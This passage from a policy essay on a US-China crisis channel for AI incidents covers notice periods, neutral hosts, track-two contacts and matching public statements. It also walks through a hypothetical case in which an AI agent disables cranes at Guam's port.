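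Ending each meeting with a published date for the next would help the political dialogue. Beijing would then have to cancel openly, whereas now it can let the talks lapse by doing nothing. American and Soviet negotiators benefited from such a date after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner in 1983. China Daily reported in October that Matt Sheehan hoped the November exchange would produce a "structured ongoing dialogue", but neither government has announced one.

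The dates could go into the "action plan" for the relationship that Xi and Trump agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua. That would be convenient, but Beijing says the relationship rests on respect for its core interests, so it would have a ready reason to cancel the AI meetings over an arms sale. A separate calendar would be safer, though Beijing has also skipped scheduled meetings on safety at sea.

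The two governments could also promise in writing not to suspend the line. In a 1971 agreement with no expiry date, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required a government to give six months' notice before leaving. A similar notice period would last beyond the weeks when anger over an arms sale to Taiwan is strongest.

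Such promises can fail, as when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, even though the treaty had no provision for suspension. Beijing ignored the defence link without suspending it, so the promise would also have to cover answering messages. The two sides could agree to acknowledge every message within 30 minutes, whatever the state of relations. Beijing could still break that promise, but a missed deadline would make the breach clear.

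### Third countries, scholars and unsigned statements

A neutral host could give the two sides a place to meet, or relay messages, when they are not speaking directly. Freeman and McFarland recall that American and Chinese officials held regular talks from the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other. Their ambassadors met in Geneva from 1955 and later in Warsaw. The Warsaw talks began in September 1958, while Chinese guns were shelling islands held by Taiwan. Poland was a Soviet ally rather than a neutral host, so the location may have mattered less than both sides' wish to talk. The meetings were reportedly little more than "structured shouting matches", yet historians credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points.

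Switzerland or Singapore could keep a backup server and a room ready for AI incidents. The host could confirm that a message had reached the Chinese mission there, but could not ensure that anyone in Beijing read it. The US and Chinese governments would also hesitate to send details of a damaged power grid through a third country.

Track two contacts are a slower backup. In 2020, unofficial contacts told the Pentagon that Beijing feared an American attack, which helped Milley know what to say when he called. Experts in the AI dialogues that NPR described could do something similar, for example by explaining that Beijing's silence meant indecision, though they could not speak for their governments. Washington has also weakened this backup by cutting back the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, which had long hosted such exchanges.

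With matching public statements, each government publishes the same sentence on its own, as Biden and Xi did in Lima, so neither has to sign a joint document. This suits governments that are reluctant to sign agreements. In February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 countries accepted in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). Beijing might find it easier to publish a promise to answer AI alerts than to sign one with a government that is arming Taiwan.

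Unsigned statements bind only if both governments publish them in the same words. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI shows how this can go wrong. Bessent announced it, AsiaOne reported, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither a military pledge nor the incident channel.

### A port stops working during a quarantine

A hypothetical case shows where these features would help. China's coast guard has begun stopping and inspecting ships bound for Taiwan. Beijing calls this a quarantine, a law enforcement measure short of a naval blockade. At 2 a.m. on the fifth night, the cranes stop working at the commercial port on Guam, an American island that supplies US bases in the Pacific.

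**Detection.** By 4 a.m. the port's engineers realise that an AI agent is rewriting the crane software faster than they can restore it. How soon Washington hears depends on whether the engineers know whom to call. In September, OpenAI urged infrastructure operators and governments to set up secure channels for such warnings, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If the report from Guam comes late, a line to Beijing cannot make up for the delay. The weekly technical notes might still help if a Chinese developer had described a similar agent in them a month earlier.

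**Attribution.** At 6 a.m. investigators find that the agent is using a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers in Malaysia. This proves little, because anyone can download such a model and rent a server. But American agencies already suspect Chinese hackers of preparing attacks on infrastructure, and the quarantine gives Beijing a motive. Officials in Washington think there is a 60% chance that Beijing is responsible. A rule covering incidents of unknown origin lets them send an alert without accusing anyone or waiting weeks for proof.

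In this scenario, the Pentagon objects to telling China that the port is down. Without an agreed procedure, officials could argue all day. If the president had approved a standard first notice in advance, the duty officer at CAISI could send it at 6.30, and the military liaison would check only that it revealed nothing sensitive. The officer in Beijing needs similar authority to confirm receipt. He Lifeng's office could then take the question directly to Xi.

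In *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, recommends clear and specific signals and warns against ultimatums. The notice therefore gives the time, the type of system affected and a few technical identifiers of the agent. In it, Washington says that it does not know the agent's origin and asks whether the same identifiers have appeared at Chinese companies or on Chinese networks. The notice does not mention the quarantine, which diplomats are arguing about elsewhere.

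Beijing confirms receipt at 6.40. Its engineers then find the same agent in the scheduling system of a port near Shanghai, and at 3 p.m. they send time-stamped logs, some of which the Americans can check against the Malaysian servers. If this evidence is six times as likely when Beijing is innocent as when it is guilty, the estimated probability of its guilt falls from 60% to 20%. That may be enough to stop a retaliatory cyberattack that night.

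Beijing might instead stay silent. A crippled port on Guam would slow American supplies, so Chinese commanders could see an advantage in leaving Washington confused. But an analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* wrote that Beijing also worries about its own telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics, and thought this gave it a real incentive to support crisis communication on AI. Beijing would be most likely to answer if it feared retaliation for something it had not done, much as it took Milley's call in 2020.

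If no receipt arrived, the Americans would try the backup server, then the Chinese mission in the host country, and finally people from the track two meetings. A drawback of weekly tests is that once a line has worked every week for a year, sudden silence looks like guilt, even if the cause is a cut cable or a frightened duty officer. Backup routes would reduce the risk of that misreading but not remove it.

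If the agent had struck Kaohsiung in Taiwan instead, Washington would also have to pass on Taiwanese evidence, which Beijing might reject.

### Deception, spying and the right to protest

A government could attack a port, then use the channel to call the attack an accident and gain a few hours. No design can prevent this. The best protection is a rule that no message delays defensive measures, so the Americans would go on guarding other ports and moving ships while they checked Beijing's logs. Beijing could also tell the same lie through its embassy, which would give engineers less to check. The danger is greater if American leaders badly want to believe the message because they fear a war.

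The channel could also help spies. A notice from Guam shows Beijing that the attack worked and reveals some of what American investigators can see. The notice should therefore contain little that the attacker does not already know, such as the time and the affected system. Satellites would show the idle cranes anyway. This resembles the "selective sharing" that Kyle Chan proposed as a starting point. Identifiers are harder to share safely, because an attacker who learns which ones the defenders have found can change them. Washington might hold some back, but the reply would then be less useful.

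Suspending talks is one way Beijing can punish Washington over Taiwan without using force, so it has its own objection to an AI channel that never closes. A Chinese official might reasonably ask Washington for something in return for giving up that option.

But Beijing would lose fairly little. It could still cancel the political dialogue, recall its ambassador or impose sanctions on arms makers, which are all more visible than an unanswered text message. Washington would also give up the right to cut the line as a punishment. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard against demands for concessions is for both governments to see the risk as roughly equal. They point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

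That argument is weaker if Beijing thinks Washington needs the warnings more. A promise to answer might then last only until the first serious crisis over Taiwan. But as long as both sides kept the promise, Washington would have less reason to protect the channel by delaying an arms sale.
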